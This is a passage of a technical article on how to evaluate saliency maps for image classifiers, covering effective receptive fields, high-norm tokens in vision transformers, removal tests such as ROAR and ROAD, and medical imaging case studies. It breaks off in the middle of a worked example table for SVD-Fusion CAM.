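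Pixels within the field have unequal influence. Along one dimension, the seven pixels have 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1 paths through the filters to the cell. In two dimensions, the central pixel has 49 paths and a corner pixel has one, so the central pixel has 49 times as much influence if all the filter weights are equal.

In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) studied this pattern in deeper networks by measuring the gradient of one cell's value with respect to each pixel. They defined the effective receptive field as the area where this influence is not negligible. For simplified networks, they proved that the influence approaches a bell curve around the centre. The curve's width grows only with the square root of the number of layers, while the theoretical field grows in proportion to the number of layers.

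They also trained a ResNet to label street scenes. Each cell corresponded to a block 16 pixels wide, and its theoretical receptive field was 505 pixels wide. The effective field had a diameter of about 100 pixels before training and almost 150 afterward. This gives some support to stretching a map over the image, since the pixels near a cell's position influence it most. But the effective field after training was still about nine times as wide as the cell's block, so an upsampler that draws an edge within that block may imply more precision than the cell has.

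### Tracing a cell back to the image

The bell curve describes an average over many images and networks. To find out what affects a particular cell in a particular photograph, Zhang and Günther change the photograph until the cell's features approach zero. FAME, their method, repeats the following step 500 times:

$$x_{n+1} = x_n - \frac{\eta}{\max|g_n|}\,g_n$$

Here $x_n$ is the image after $n$ steps, and $g_n$ is the gradient, which gives the rate at which the sum of the cell's absolute feature values changes with each pixel. The step size $\eta$ is 1/255, or one level of brightness in an ordinary digital photograph. Pixels with a larger gradient change more. The absolute difference between the original and final images, slightly blurred, maps the pixels that affect the cell.

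Zhang and Günther applied this to the 7 by 7 feature map of a ResNet-101. In a photograph of a bear, some cells depended on a small area such as the head or an ear, while others depended on much of the body and the background. The problem was clearer in face recognition. In the shallowest of three networks, each cell depended mainly on a nearby part of the face, but in the two deeper ones, cells in the top row depended on the centre of the face. Stretching a map from such a network over the image would put evidence from the nose on the forehead or the hair.

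One possible reason is that these networks process aligned faces and feed every cell separately into the next layer. The nose is always in about the same place, so nothing in the training requires its features to stay in the cells that cover it. This is also the type of network for which HiResCAM and Grad-CAM differ, so the proof about cells may apply where a cell's position is least informative about pixels.

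Zhang and Günther's evidence about cells consists of pictures, and they don't measure how far the influential pixels lie from their cells across many images. FAME also shows which changes would most easily suppress a cell's features, and the pixels it changes may differ from those that produced the features.

FAME can also explain a class score directly, without a coarse map. When the top 10% of pixels were removed from ImageNet images, FAME scored 0.43 on a measure of how much the network's performance fell, compared with 0.27 for Grad-CAM and HiResCAM. At 50%, it scored slightly lower than both. Following the gradient all the way to the pixels therefore seems to help most in finding a small set of important pixels. The paper doesn't include a randomisation test, so it is unclear how much of the fine pattern depends on the learned weights.

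### How transformers mix their tokens

In a vision transformer, a token's theoretical receptive field is the whole image after a single layer. Self-attention computes a weighted average of vectors from all the tokens and adds it to the token's old vector. In simplified form, leaving out the learned transformations, the update for token $i$ is

$$h_i^{\text{new}} = h_i + \sum_j a_{ij}\,h_j$$

where the attention weights $a_{ij}$ are positive and add up to 1. Suppose a patch of bare wall has a fur value of 0 and a patch of dog has a fur value of 6. If the wall token gives 0.7 of its attention to itself and 0.3 to the dog token, its new fur value is 0 + 0.7·0 + 0.3·6 = 1.8. A CAM that gives fur a positive weight would now mark the wall as evidence for "dog". This would be correct for the token, but the wall contains no fur.

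The skip connection, which keeps the old vector in the sum, helps tokens retain their local content. In large transformers, however, some tokens lose much of it. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found that 2.37% of patch tokens in the largest version of DINOv2 had a norm (vector length) above 150, while most had one below 100. These high-norm tokens appeared mainly in uniform background areas, where a patch closely resembles its neighbours. They emerged around layer 15 of 40, only after a third of training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes.

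To test what the tokens contained, the researchers then trained linear models to predict a patch's position or its pixels from one token. They also trained classifiers to label a whole image from one randomly chosen token of each kind.

| Test | Normal token | High-norm token |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the patch, accuracy (%) | 41.7 | 22.8 |
| Reconstruction of its pixels, error | 18.38 | 25.23 |
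| ImageNet class, accuracy (%) | 65.8 | 69.0 |
| Aircraft model, accuracy (%) | 17.1 | 79.1 |
| Car model, accuracy (%) | 10.8 | 85.2 |

High-norm tokens contain less information than other tokens about their own patch and much more about the image as a whole. The difference in whole-image information is small on ImageNet but very large for aircraft and cars. A token over empty sky can therefore be enough to identify an aircraft elsewhere in the picture. If a classifier uses that token, a map that shows exactly which tokens it used will highlight the sky.

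### What registers change

Darcet and colleagues proposed giving the network extra tokens, called registers, that belong to no patch and are discarded at the output. They suggested that large networks store information in uninformative patches, and that registers would be a better place for it. After training with registers, the high-norm patch tokens disappeared. One register was enough to remove the visible artefacts, although they used four in their main experiments. With registers, the score of a method that finds objects without labels rose from 35.3 to 55.4 on one dataset for DINOv2, but fell from 38.8 to 37.1 for OpenCLIP.

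The cleaner maps are not necessarily more faithful. A transformer computes its output from an extra token, the class token, and many researchers visualise the attention weights that this token gives to the patches in the last layer. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, tested whether those patches determine the output. In four sizes of DINOv2 with registers, they restricted the last attention step to the patches alone or to the registers alone and compared each result with the normal output.

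In the two smaller models, the patches alone reproduced the structure of the output almost perfectly. In the largest model, with 1.1 billion parameters, the registers reproduced it better than the patches did. For one photograph, the cosine similarity between the patches' contribution and the full output of the attention step was −0.0092, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The attention map for this photograph looked clean, but it covered only the patches' contribution, which hardly resembled the output. Lappe and Giese note that the mismatch is smaller for other images.

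They found a similar mismatch in the largest model without registers, where most of the class token's final content came through the skip connection from earlier layers. They recommend building interpretable models without registers and without that connection. But their experiment covers only the last layer. All image-specific information in the registers originally came from the patches, so a method that follows the computation through all layers could still trace it back to them.

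Later studies investigated where the high-norm tokens come from. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces them to a small set of neurons and moves those neurons' activity to an extra token without retraining the network. Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, attribute the artefacts to "lazy aggregation", in which the class token uses background patches as a shortcut for representing the whole image.

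Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, tracked background tokens that end up receiving more of the class token's attention than any object patch. In a large DINOv2 model, these tokens first attended unusually strongly to the class token, with that attention reaching 0.40 at layer 15. Their norms rose sharply only around layer 17, and the class token began to concentrate its attention on them around layers 18 to 20.

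The order of events alone doesn't prove a cause, so Ma and colleagues limited how much attention patches could give to the class token. Lower limits led to smaller norms in the affected tokens. When they blocked this attention completely, the average norm of the affected tokens fell by 76%, from 523 to 124, while the norms of ordinary background tokens fell by only 8%. The class token's attention to the affected tokens also fell by 60%, although they had not altered it directly. This is strong evidence that the patches' attention to the class token is one cause of the large norms. There are probably other causes, because the affected norms remained more than twice as large as those of other tokens.

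Researchers also disagree about what high-norm tokens contain. According to *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026), register features correspond more to high-level visual concepts, and features of high-norm patch tokens more to structure and texture. If so, registers don't simply take over the information that high-norm patch tokens held. Either way, the position of a high-norm token is a poor guide to which part of the image its features describe.

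### The highlighted corner

A convolutional network can produce a similar puzzle at the edge of an image. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, trained linear classifiers, called probes, to recognise concepts such as "building" from the features of a ResNet-50. For each concept, they used 50 images that contained it and 50 that didn't. They multiplied the features in each cell by the probe's weights and summed over the channels, as HiResCAM does for a network with one fully connected layer. After they spread the probe's constant term evenly over the cells, the map's values added up exactly to the probe's output.

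The maps for "building" often highlighted an upper corner of the image. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suspect that the probe used the corner to check for sky, which would indicate an outdoor scene. But a sky detector should respond to the whole sky, not just one corner. So they also suspect padding, the zeros that a network adds around an image so that its filters can operate at the border. These zeros make cells near the edge different from the rest, which can give later layers information about where a feature lies in the image.

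The study doesn't test either explanation, but it shows that the corner highlight depends on how the probe is trained. When the researchers summed each channel over all positions, so that the probe could no longer weight the corner separately, the highlight became much weaker. The probe probably did rely on the corner cell, as the original map showed, but the map doesn't show whether the cell's features came from sky, the border or something farther away. Changing only the pixels under the corner and measuring how the cell's contribution changes would begin to answer that.

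### From a cell to the pixels beneath it

In a network that meets the conditions of the proof, a HiResCAM value of 6 means that the cell's features added 6 to the class score, compared with features of zero. The same holds for patch tokens that feed directly into a linear classifier. The map therefore lets us compare cells, find those that lowered a class's score, and predict how the score would change if we set a cell's features to zero.

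Deleting the pixels beneath a cell can change the score by a different amount than deleting the cell itself. Suppose a dog's ear lies under a cell with a value of 6 but also produces half the features of a neighbouring cell with a value of 4. If hiding the ear removed all of the first cell's contribution and half of the second's, the score would fall by 8. If the first cell's features came mainly from the dog's body, hiding the ear might barely change the score. Even when a cell is blank, the pixels beneath it may affect the score through other cells, as in the network with the disconnected strip.

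A statement about cells supports one about pixels only with further evidence, such as a measurement of the cell's effective receptive field or a test that changes the image itself. A finer grid doesn't provide this evidence. If the cell at a lamp's position contains features from a dog across the room, an upsampler can fit the highlight perfectly to the lamp, and the map will still highlight the wrong object.

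## Breast MRI: testing a map by removing what it highlights

Removal tests work for maps of any resolution. But their results depend heavily on what replaces the removed pixels, as a 2026 study of breast scans shows, and on how large the removed pieces are, as other experiments show.

### Deletion and insertion curves

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) popularised the deletion and insertion tests. The deletion test removes pixels in order, from the highest map value to the lowest, and records the network's confidence in the class after each step. The score is the area under the resulting curve. If the map is faithful, confidence falls early and the area is small. The insertion test starts from an empty or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a faithful map gives a large area.

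Suppose a network is 90% confident that a photograph shows a dog, and two maps rank its pixels differently:

| Share of pixels removed or restored | Map A, deletion | Map B, deletion | Map A, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 25% | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 75% | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 100% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Area | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.70 |

One gets the area by averaging the confidence at the two ends of each step, multiplying by the step's width, and adding the results. For map A's deletion curve, this gives 0.25 · (0.65 + 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.10) = 0.30. Map A does better than map B because the top quarter of map A's pixels contains most of what the network uses.

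The curve depends only on how the map ranks the pixels, so doubling every value in the map leaves it unchanged. A finer map can score differently from a coarse one only if it ranks the pixels differently. If a map is zero over most of the image, the order of those pixels is arbitrary, and the later part of the curve provides little information about the map.

Petsiuk and colleagues started the insertion test from a blurred image, because an oval region on a plain canvas can look like a balloon to a classifier. In the deletion test, they replaced pixels with a constant value, because a good classifier can often guess what a small blurred area contained.

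### Four ways to remove a patch

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen tested seven saliency methods on a breast MRI classifier. They used 1,022 scans of single breasts, each labeled "no lesion", "benign" or "malignant", and 116 of them formed the test set. In the classifier, a DINOv3 network computes features for each slice of a scan, and a second transformer combines the slices into one prediction.

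The classifier was right on 57% of the test scans and found 53% of the malignant cases. Poolpol and colleagues correctly argue that a map should show what a network relies on even if the network is often wrong, but they acknowledge that the methods might rank differently on a stronger network.

They reduced every map to one value per patch, removed patches in steps of 5%, and compared four ways of removing them. Black and white masking replaced a patch with a value far outside the range of the test scans. Minimum-intensity masking used the darkest value in the same scan. Attention masking left the scan unchanged and prevented the transformer from using the removed tokens. If $s_{ij}$ measures how well tokens $i$ and $j$ match, and $K$ is the set of tokens that remain, the attention weights become

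$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{r\in K} e^{s_{ir}}} \ \text{ for } j \in K, \qquad a_{ij} = 0 \ \text{ otherwise}$$

If a token gave attention weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three others, removing the first of the three would rescale the remaining weights to 0.6 and 0.4. This method avoids giving the network an image with a blank region.

The table gives the area under the deletion curve (lower is better), averaged over the three classes, for a random order and four of the methods.

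| Order of removal | Black | White | Minimum intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black masking, every method that produces a separate map for each class scored between 0.346 and 0.358, about the same as masking patches in random order. A network that gave the same three probabilities to every scan would have an average confidence of one third. The scores are close to this, which suggests that black patches soon made the output almost independent of what remained of the scan. With attention masking, masking patches in random order reduced confidence much less, so the test could distinguish between the methods.

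On a malignant scan, Grad-CAM's map looked more diffuse than the others, although all the class-specific methods marked the lesion. Yet Grad-CAM beat HiResCAM on deletion with attention masking, and their 95% confidence intervals did not overlap (0.314 to 0.358 for Grad-CAM, 0.390 to 0.444 for HiResCAM). Grad-CAM also led on insertion, 0.637 to 0.583. HiResCAM's proof of exactness doesn't apply here, because the second transformer comes between the patch features and the class score.

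This result is evidence against judging a map by how tightly it fits a lesion, but it comes from one network and 116 scans. The study also tested every method with one value per patch, so it doesn't compare resolutions.

When Poolpol and colleagues averaged each method's maps over the three classes, Grad-CAM's deletion area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, not far from random, while HiResCAM's barely changed. Grad-CAM's advantage therefore came from distinguishing one class from another. An upsampler whose weights don't depend on the class can't add information that distinguishes classes, even if it sharpens the map's edges.

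### Retraining the network

A network that has only seen whole images may react to the damage itself when part of an image is removed, and black patches are an extreme case of this problem. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new ResNet-50 trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information was still there, but the original network couldn't use it because the images were unfamiliar.

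Their test, ROAR (Remove and Retrain), therefore trains a new network for each saliency method:

1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels, for example 30% of them, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A larger fall means a better map.

Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random order, and no better than a simple edge filter. Two methods that combine the gradients of 15 noisy copies of an image, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two tended to remove whole objects while the others removed scattered pixels, but left the reason for future work.

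Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that retraining creates its own problem, because the network being tested is no longer the one the maps explain. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) also objects that a conclusion about the retrained network may not hold for the original. If a classifier relies on a dog's ears and someone removes them from every photograph, a new classifier can learn to use the tail. Its accuracy may barely fall, even though the map was right about the first classifier.

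Another objection is that the shape or position of the removed area can reveal the answer. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, imagine a network that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good map highlights the object, so the test greys it out, but the grey area still shows which side the object was on. The retrained network can use this to answer correctly, so its accuracy stays high and the good map gets a bad score.

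They express this with mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. For the class $C$, the mask $M$ and the altered image $x'$,

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x'\,|\,M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M\,|\,x')$$

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask's shape. The third cancels some of the second, but it is zero if one can reconstruct the mask exactly from the masked image, as when the fill colour occurs nowhere else in the image.

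### Filling the holes

Rong and colleagues propose an alternative, ROAD (Remove and Debias), which makes the mask harder to detect. It fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours and adds a little noise. The four direct neighbours each have a weight of 1/6, and the four diagonal ones 1/12. Where neighbouring pixels are missing too, ROAD solves for all their values together. Rong and colleagues found that with ROAD, the rankings depended much less on whether they removed the most or the least important pixels first. They could also skip the retraining, which cut computation by up to 99%.

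*Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes another remedy, Eval-X, which trains a single new network on images with half of the pixels masked at random. Because these masks don't depend on the image, their shapes can't reveal the class during training. The objection that the new network isn't the one being explained still applies.

The shape of the hole matters especially for image-guided upsampling. If the edges of a fine map follow a bird exactly, deleting the highlighted area leaves a bird-shaped hole, which could still reveal the bird. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) found a sign of this effect in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*. They removed random regions from photographs, using either squares or regions outlined by SAM. With three simple fills, networks stayed more confident in the original class when the regions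 followed SAM's outlines. A deletion test could therefore penalise a sharp map for its accurate outline, and an insertion test on a plain canvas could reward the same map for it.

ROAD doesn't remove every bias towards particular shapes either. Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred saliency maps slightly before running the tests in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the network. Yet it improved the average score in 76 of 81 comparisons using ROAR and 78 of 81 using ROAD. Replacing each map value with the highest value nearby, which also adds no information, improved scores almost as often.

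They also construct a case in which a map scores better when it contains no information about the network. An image has two pixels, each black or white at random, and its label is the colour of the first. One map ranks the pixels by their importance to a given model. A second map ignores the model and always ranks the first pixel highest. Removing that pixel always removes the information needed to predict the label, so the second map gets the better score, even though it would be the same for any model. ROAR can thus favour a map that highlights the pixels that determine the label, even if the network relies on others.

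### Dots, blobs and patch averages

A removal test that averages the map over patches erases the fine detail before testing it, so it can't show whether the map put a bright pixel in the right place within a patch. Suppose one patch has four pixels with map values 8, 0, 0 and 0, and a neighbouring patch has 1, 1, 1 and 1. The averages are 2 and 1, so the test removes the first patch first. Moving the 8 to any other pixel in that patch gives the same averages, the same removal order and the same score.

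The breast study removed whole patches, as did *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (Kibria and Lafond, 2026), which compared bird classifiers using maps with 14 by 14 cells. Removing whole patches is reasonable for maps that contain one value per patch. For an upsampled map, it would average away most of the detail that distinguishes the map from the coarse one.

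Removing single pixels keeps the detail but makes the arrangement of the removed pixels matter. Song and colleagues compared two masks that have nothing to do with any network: scattered random pixels and one random rectangle of the same total area. They retrained a ResNet-50 on bird photographs with each kind of mask:

| Share of the image removed | Accuracy, scattered pixels (%) | Accuracy, one rectangle (%) |
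|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6 | 65.9 |
| 50% | 71.0 | 28.2 |
| 90% | 62.0 | 5.3 |

Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so a network can learn to recognise an image despite scattered dots, while a rectangle may hide the whole head. ROAR treats lower accuracy as a sign of a better explanation, so the rectangle scores much better even though both masks are uninformative. On all three datasets, a linear fit using only a map's smoothness explained at least 82% of the variation in accuracy. This probably helps explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which remove whole objects, did so well in the original experiments.

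Scattered dots can greatly reduce accuracy when the network isn't retrained, as the fall to 0.5% shows. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) attributes this to isolated pixels, which make an image unfamiliar to the network whether or not they contain evidence. A finely speckled map could therefore score well in a plain deletion test and poorly in ROAR for reasons unrelated to the network's decision.

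Deletion and insertion scores can also favour different resolutions. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) varied the grid of a single saliency method. As the grid became finer, the deletion area fell from 0.097 to 0.090 (lower is better), but the insertion area also fell, from 0.402 to 0.340 (higher is better). Removing the small region highlighted by a sharp map hurts the network's prediction, but a broader map restores more of the secondary evidence the network needs to recognise an object from nothing. A paper that reported only one of these scores could make the finer grid look either better or worse.

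Blücher and colleagues examined how much such choices affect rankings. They divided each of 100 ImageNet photographs into 25, 100, 500 or 5,000 regions, so a region in a 224-by-224-pixel image ranged from about 2,000 pixels down to 10. Combining these four settings with five ways of filling the removed regions and two networks gave 40 versions of the test. These versions produced 17 different rankings of the same saliency methods when the most important regions were removed first, and 23 when the least important were removed first. The number of regions predicted how far a ranking differed from the most common one at least as well as the fill did, and much better than the choice of network.

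The effect of a fill also depends on the size of the regions. Simple fills, such as the average colour, disturbed the networks less when the regions were large, while inpainting, which generates plausible content from the surroundings, worked better with small regions. A fill that works well at one resolution therefore needs to be checked again if the resolution of the test changes.

To make the rankings more stable, Blücher and colleagues take the area when the least important regions are removed first and subtract the area when the most important are removed first. If these areas are 0.70 and 0.30, the score is 0.40. A random order scores zero on average with any fill. Using this score reduced the number of different rankings across the 40 versions to 7, and the remaining disagreements were among neighbouring, low-ranked methods.

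A ranking can be stable without reflecting fine detail. In Blücher and colleagues' final comparison, which used 25 regions, methods that measure the effect of removing whole regions scored up to 0.47, while the best pixel-level method scored 0.35. They conclude that the region-based methods are more faithful. But each pixel-level map was averaged over regions of about 2,000 pixels, so its score couldn't reflect any finer detail.

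Other recent work confirms that the details of a test affect its result. *Evaluate with the Inverse* (2025) compares a map's score with the score from reversing the removal order. This improved on comparing with a single random order, but the improvement was smaller when the researchers removed single pixels than when they removed blocks. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* shows that someone could choose seemingly harmless settings to make a particular method win, and recommends ranking methods across many settings.

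### Broad and compact maps of a signing hand

Ahmed and Syfullah compared Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ maps from a small convolutional network that recognises 38 hand signs of Bangla Sign Language. Both sets of maps came from the same layer and had 14 by 14 cells. The Grad-CAM maps covered the whole hand and a little of its surroundings. Grad-CAM++, which replaces Grad-CAM's plain average of the gradients with a weighted one, produced maps that fitted tightly around the fingers.

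On 200 test images, with a blurred fill, the broader maps did better in both tests:

| Order of pixels | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.211 | 0.605 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.110 | 0.774 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.081 | 0.888 |

Ahmed and Syfullah conclude that the network uses evidence from the whole hand, so the broader map describes it more accurately. They also cite average drop, which was 97.4% for Grad-CAM++ and 53.7% for Grad-CAM, but that measure favours any map that leaves more of the image visible. The deletion result is better evidence, because deletion tends to favour sharp maps and Grad-CAM still scored better. Part of the gap may come from the large areas where a compact map's values are near zero and barely rank the pixels. Scoring the first 5% or 10% of pixels removed separately would show whether Grad-CAM++ at least found the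 most important ones.

The same study also gives a reason to want finer maps. The most common of the network's 40 errors was confusing two signs that both look like a fist with a thumb. The maps for the correct and predicted signs highlighted the same part of the hand, and the difference between the signs was too small for a 14 by 14 grid to show. Maps from an earlier layer had separate peaks on individual fingers, but Ahmed and Syfullah report no deletion or insertion scores for those maps.

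### Testing resolution at equal area

None of these experiments compares a coarse map with an upsampled version of itself across several removal sizes. Such a comparison could work as follows for a network with 16-pixel patches:

1. Compute one coarse map, stretch it by bilinear interpolation, and make a finer version from the same features and classifier.
2. Divide the image into square blocks 32 pixels wide, and average both maps over each block.
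3. Remove the same area for both maps, for example the top 5%, 15% and 30% of blocks, and record how far the class score falls.
4. Move each set of removed blocks to several random positions, wrapping it around the image's edges if necessary. Subtract the average fall there from the fall at the original position.
5. Repeat with blocks 16, 8 and 4 pixels wide, with at least two fills, and with the lowest-ranked blocks first.

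*Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) already reports results at 5%, 15% and 30% of pixels for a model that describes images in words. These results show why testing a single area size isn't enough. On everyday photographs, restoring the top 5% of pixels recovered almost nothing with any of the seven methods, so the insertion test couldn't distinguish them. At 30%, the normalised scores ranged from about 16 to 46.

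The fourth step controls for the shape of the removed area. Suppose removing the finer map's selection lowers the score by 0.40, and removing the same pattern of blocks elsewhere lowers it by 0.25. For the bilinear map, the drops are 0.35 and 0.10. Removing the finer map's selection causes the larger drop, but only 0.15 of it depends on where the blocks are, compared with 0.25 for the bilinear map. *A Super-pixel-based Approach to the Stable Interpretation of Neural Networks* (2024) uses a related control, comparing regions that follow the image with the same number of square patches and the same number of random groups of pixels.

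The two maps should score almost the same with 32-pixel blocks, because averaging removes most of the difference between them. If the finer map gains an advantage as the blocks become smaller than a cell, and keeps it after the subtraction and with different fills, its detail probably marks something the network uses. If the advantage disappears after the subtraction, it came from the pattern of holes.

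Attention masking worked best in the breast study, but it can't carry out the most important part of this comparison. It removes whole tokens, so it can't remove one half of a patch and keep the other. Testing regions smaller than a patch requires altering the pixels themselves. Inpainting keeps small alterations realistic, but it may redraw what it was supposed to remove. If it fills a 4-pixel gap in a dog's ear using the surrounding pixels, the score will hardly fall, even if the network relies on that ear.

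## Brain tumours: objects smaller than a grid cell

In the brain scans that Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues used to test SVD-Fusion CAM, the average pituitary tumour fills 1.4% of the image. The last feature map of their classifier has 8 by 8 cells, each covering 1.6% of the image, so the average tumour is smaller than one cell. Changing the channel weights cannot show where in that cell the tumour lies, and an image-guided upsampler could only estimate its position from the brightness of the scan. Small objects are therefore the strongest case for higher resolution, provided that the finer values come from the network.

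### Finer cells from the same network

A convolutional network computes finer grids in its earlier layers than in its last layer. Each cell in an earlier layer has its own features and gradients, so a map from that layer needs no guide image. Its cells also usually depend on fewer pixels than those of the last layer, so stretching the map over the image is safer.

But Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM maps become much less specific to the class at earlier layers. A channel in an early layer may respond to any bright edge, and Grad-CAM gives that channel the same weight everywhere, even though a bright edge might matter for the class "tumour" in one place and be irrelevant along the skull.

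Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, in *LayerCAM*, give each cell its own weight instead. If $g_{ij}^k$ is the gradient of the class score with respect to the feature $A_{ij}^k$ in channel $k$ at cell $(i,j)$, the map is

$$L_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}(g_{ij}^k)\,A_{ij}^k\Big)$$

*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) points out that this is HiResCAM with negative gradients set to zero. Jiang and colleagues computed such maps at several layers and combined them to locate objects. They evaluated the maps on localisation and segmentation.

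A study of brain haemorrhages shows how much the separate weights matter. In *Benchmarking Class Activation Map Methods for Explainable Brain Hemorrhage Classification*, Rafati, Hoseyni and colleagues (2025) trained a network to recognise CT slices with bleeding and compared its maps with outlines of the bleeding. The scores below are Dice coefficients, calculated as twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas, so 1 is a perfect match.

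| Method | Weights | Last layer | Earlier, finer layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | One per cell and channel | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| LayerCAM | One per cell and channel | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Grad-CAM | One per channel | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| Grad-CAM++ | One per channel | 0.37 | 0.08 |

The finer layer improved both methods with separate weights and made the other two much worse. Rafati and colleagues chose the best threshold for each method and layer, which inflates all the scores but doesn't explain such a large difference. They ran no removal or randomisation test, so their result supports only the localisation claim.

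Poly-CAM combines layers differently. Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer (2022), in *POLY-CAM*, start with a class map from the last layer and refine it one layer at a time:

$$P_l = \mathrm{LNorm}(M_l)\odot \mathrm{up}(P_{l+1})$$

Here $P_{l+1}$ is the map so far, "up" stretches it to the next finer grid, and $M_l$ is a weighted sum of the channels at layer $l$. LNorm divides each value in $M_l$ by the average of its block, the group of fine cells beneath one coarse cell. Suppose a coarse cell has a value of 6 and the four fine cells beneath it have values 0, 1, 1 and 2. Their average is 1, so the refined values are 0, 6, 6 and 12, which still average 6, ignoring the smoothing between cells. The late layer determines how much evidence each block receives, and the earlier layer distributes it within the block.

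Poly-CAM is similar to image-guided upsampling, but it uses the network's own features instead of the photograph, and its channel weights depend on the class. To set the weights, Englebert and colleagues hide or reveal the parts of the image where a channel is active and record how the network's confidence changes.

Features from early layers can still resemble an edge map. *REGION-CAM* (Cai and Abhayaratne, 2025) grouped similar cells in early layers and obtained object boundaries that were the same for every class. Detail that comes from the network's computation may therefore have little to do with its decision about a particular class, and only a test can show whether it is relevant.

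Poly-CAM provides some evidence of this kind. On 2,000 ImageNet photographs, adding four finer layers improved the deletion area (lower is better) from 0.18 to 0.15 for VGG16 and from 0.31 to 0.28 for ResNet-50. It also slightly improved the insertion area (higher is better), from 0.60 to 0.61 for VGG16 and from 0.65 to 0.67 for ResNet-50. VGG16's finest layer did much worse alone, with a deletion area of 0.23 and an insertion area of 0.49. In a randomisation test, example maps lost their focus on the class soon after Englebert and colleagues randomised the classifier's last layer.

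*CAMERAS* (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2021) gets a finer grid from the last layer by enlarging the image. It runs the network on copies of the image in up to seven sizes, from 224 to about 1,000 pixels a side. At the largest size, the last layer of ResNet-50 has about 31 by 31 cells instead of 7 by 7. The method stretches the features and gradients from every run to the original image size and averages them separately across runs. It then multiplies the two averages at every pixel and sums over the channels.

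With ResNet-50, CAMERAS outscored Grad-CAM in the pointing game by 94.2% to 90.4% on Pascal VOC and by 69.9% to 57.3% on COCO. With VGG16, it scored slightly lower than Grad-CAM on VOC and only 1.2 points higher on COCO. This may be because VGG16's last grid is already finer, which leaves less to gain.

Jalwana and colleagues argue that the detail in CAMERAS maps comes from the model because bilinear interpolation is the only outside influence. However, an enlarged copy of the image, like the enlarged tiles in FeatSharp, may let the network use evidence that it could not use at the original size. CAMERAS reduces this risk by leaving out any copy that changes the predicted class, but the network could still reach the same prediction from different evidence. LayerCAM avoids the problem because all its layers come from a single run on the original image.

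By contrast, *F-CAM* (Belharbi, Sarraf and colleagues, 2021) trains an additional decoder to produce full-resolution maps. The decoder's training rewards large regions and boundaries that follow colour. These assumptions may help it find whole objects, but they describe what objects tend to look like and provide no evidence about the classifier.

### Patterns in the gradient matrix

SVD-Fusion CAM combines separate weights for each cell with maps from two layers. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues begin by arranging the gradients of one layer in a matrix $G$, with a row for each cell and a column for each channel. Grad-CAM replaces every column with its average, while HiResCAM uses the matrix unchanged. SVD-Fusion CAM keeps only its strongest patterns, which it finds by singular value decomposition (SVD):

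$$G = \sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \hat G_k = \sum_{i\le k}\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each pattern consists of a list $u_i$ with one number per cell, a list $v_i$ with one number per channel, and a strength $\sigma_i$. The rank $k$ is the number of patterns kept. The method multiplies each feature by the matching entry of $\hat G_k$, sums over the channels and sets negative results to zero.

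Suppose a layer has four cells and two channels:

| Cell | Features | Gradients | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM | Strongest pattern only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 1, 1 | 4, 2 | 1.25 | 6 | 6 |
| Top right | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
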